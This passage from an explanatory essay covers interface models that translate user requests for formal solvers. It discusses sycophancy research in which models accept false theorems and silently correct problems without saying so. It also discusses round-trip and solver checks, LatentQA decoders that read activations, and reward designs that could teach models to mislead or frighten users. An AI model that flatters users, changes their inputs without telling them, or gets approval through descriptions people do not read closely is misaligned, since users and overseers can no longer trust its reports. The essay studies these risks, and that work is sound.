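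Part of this behavior, which Petrov and colleagues call sycophancy, looks like inability. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it could not. Models also accepted false theorems more often, by up to 15.6 points, when the researchers made a theorem look like the model's own invention, an increase that eagerness to please the user would not explain.

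If the solver were a proof checker, a bogus proof would fail. The risk would then be in the translation, because the interface model can change the problem. Petrov and colleagues found that models did better when told to check a problem before solving it (DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by 34.1 points), but mainly because they solved the correct version without saying that they had changed it. The researchers count these replies as non-sycophantic but note that an explicit correction is better. Training on fixed targets helped only a little. The researchers collected 13,000 suitable replies and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a subset in which 90% of the replies identified and corrected a false statement. The model's rate of false proofs fell from 55.6% to 51.0%.

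Silently repairing a user's input could do more harm in a two-part system than in a chat, because the user receives a verified result. Suppose the engineer mistypes the length of a span and the interface model substitutes a length that seems more likely. The solver then gives a correct answer for a bridge that may not be the one the engineer meant. Rewarding the interface model for writing problems that the solver can finish would encourage such substitutions even without a rater. But if the translation were strictly literal, the solver would use the mistyped length.

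Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with 18 textbook statements that were false as written or had lost their context. A translator could render them literally or repair them, and a judge might reject either choice. A developer could avoid this by making each training target a literal translation plus a separate note on any suspected mistake. The engineer would then decide which version to solve.

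### Round-trip and solver-side checks

A round-trip check tests a formal problem by translating it back:

1. The interface model turns the request $x$ into a formal problem $p$.
2. A second model, which has not seen $x$, turns $p$ into a sentence $x'$.
3. A person or a third model compares $x'$ with $x$ and rejects $p$ if their meanings differ.

If the engineer asked about 40 tonnes and $x'$ mentions 30, the check fails. The check can also reveal an assumption he never stated, such as a grade of steel, if the second model mentions it. But two errors can cancel out. In the matrix example, the second model would probably describe the formal condition as "closed under inverses", as the textbook does, and the check would pass.

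Solver-side checks use the solver to examine the problem before answering it. The simplest checks confirm that the problem compiles and that its units agree. The solver can then look for a case that satisfies all the assumptions, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. It can also try extreme cases, such as the zero matrix, which would have exposed the faulty translation above.

A more demanding check compares two translations of the same request by using a prover to try to derive each from the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted statements, and Lean certified 113 pairs as equivalent. The other 70 remained undecided, because failing to find a proof does not show that two statements differ. The check also passes if both translators make the same mistake.

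For the bridge, the solver could check for missing information without a rating by repeating the calculation with several plausible grades of steel. If the capacity ranges from 31 to 40 tonnes, the answer depends on the grade, and the system should ask the engineer which one it is.

None of these checks can establish what the person meant. When the solver refutes a formal statement, the translation may be wrong, or the request itself may be false, as in *BrokenMath*. The engineer can help by confirming the formal problem before the solver runs, as users of the ABDA-NL tool do with each new statement. His confirmation is a form of approval, but he gives it before he knows the result, so the model cannot get it by reporting a figure he likes. But if a developer used these confirmations as a reward, the model might learn to describe problems in ways that engineers accept without reading closely.

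### Putting a network's internal state into words

The outward step is easiest when the solver returns a number, because a program can put it into a template. It is harder when the useful information is somewhere in a long record or in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a decoder to answer questions about a language model's activations. They told the model to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, then asked it an ordinary question and recorded its activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the resulting behaviour. The decoder started as a copy of the model under study and learned to produce these answers from the activations. It trained on 16,732 examples, and nobody rated its replies.

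In one test, the researchers secretly told a model to impersonate one of 25 people, and the decoder had to work out which. The 8-billion-parameter version identified 100% of a varied list and 92% of a list of scientists, while a 1-billion-parameter version identified 30% and 12%. In another test, the decoder answered factual questions about a subject from the activations that represented it. Its accuracy ranged from 39% for a star's constellation to 90% for an athlete's sport. On average, it was 38 points more accurate than Patchscopes, an earlier method that does not train the decoder.

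These tests have known answers, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that in general there is no ground truth for what activations represent, and that the decoder may make things up. The training answers described the instruction or the behaviour it should cause, so they were only indirect evidence about the model's internal state. In some examples, the researchers had to hide the instruction's activations so that the decoder couldn't read the answer from them. The decoder may also have become a human simulator, which could score just as well on these pairs. However, the researchers could also use the decoder to steer the model's behaviour, which would be surprising if its answers had no connection to the activations. Using fixed pairs removed the need for a rater, but the pairs could not supply correct answers to questions that nobody knew how to answer.

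### Which direction can do without approval

The outward step can have a round-trip check too. A reader model that has not seen the solver's result reads the answer and states the bridge's capacity, and a program compares this with the solver's figure. "The analysis gives 31 tonnes, nine below your figure" passes. "Your estimate is about right" fails, because nobody could recover 31 from it. But an answer that gives the 31, calls it conservative and praises the engineer's experience would also pass, and he might still put up his 40-tonne sign. The check would also miss an omission, such as a missing warning about the weld, unless the designer had anticipated it and listed the warning as required content.

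A stricter version scores the translation by whether the reader model can then correctly say if a 40-tonne lorry may cross. This measures understanding instead of liking. However, the score now depends on the reader's belief, so the causal diagram allows a control incentive on that belief. An incentive to make the reader believe the solver's result is much better than one to make him believe whatever pleases him, but it would also reward frightening him into the right belief.

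The inward step therefore doesn't need approval as a training signal, at least where a program can generate the pairs and the solver can test the result. It still needs the person to confirm what he meant. The outward step doesn't need approval for figures, units and a fixed list of warnings, which fit a template. Free explanation does need it, because somebody has to judge which facts matter most and how strongly to state them. An expert who has the solver's result could make that judgment in advance, by writing the targets or the list of warnings, so it doesn't have to come from the engineer's reaction to each reply.

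No study appears to have trained one interface model with all three objectives. Huang and colleagues compared training on fixed pairs with reinforcement learning, but only for the inward step. Their rater was a language model that checked meaning, not a user hoping for a particular figure. Their experiment also did not test myopia, because each translation earned its whole reward at once, leaving no later rewards to ignore. Myopia would matter only if the score for the final answer also counted towards the reward for the formal problem, much as in the test-writing experiment.
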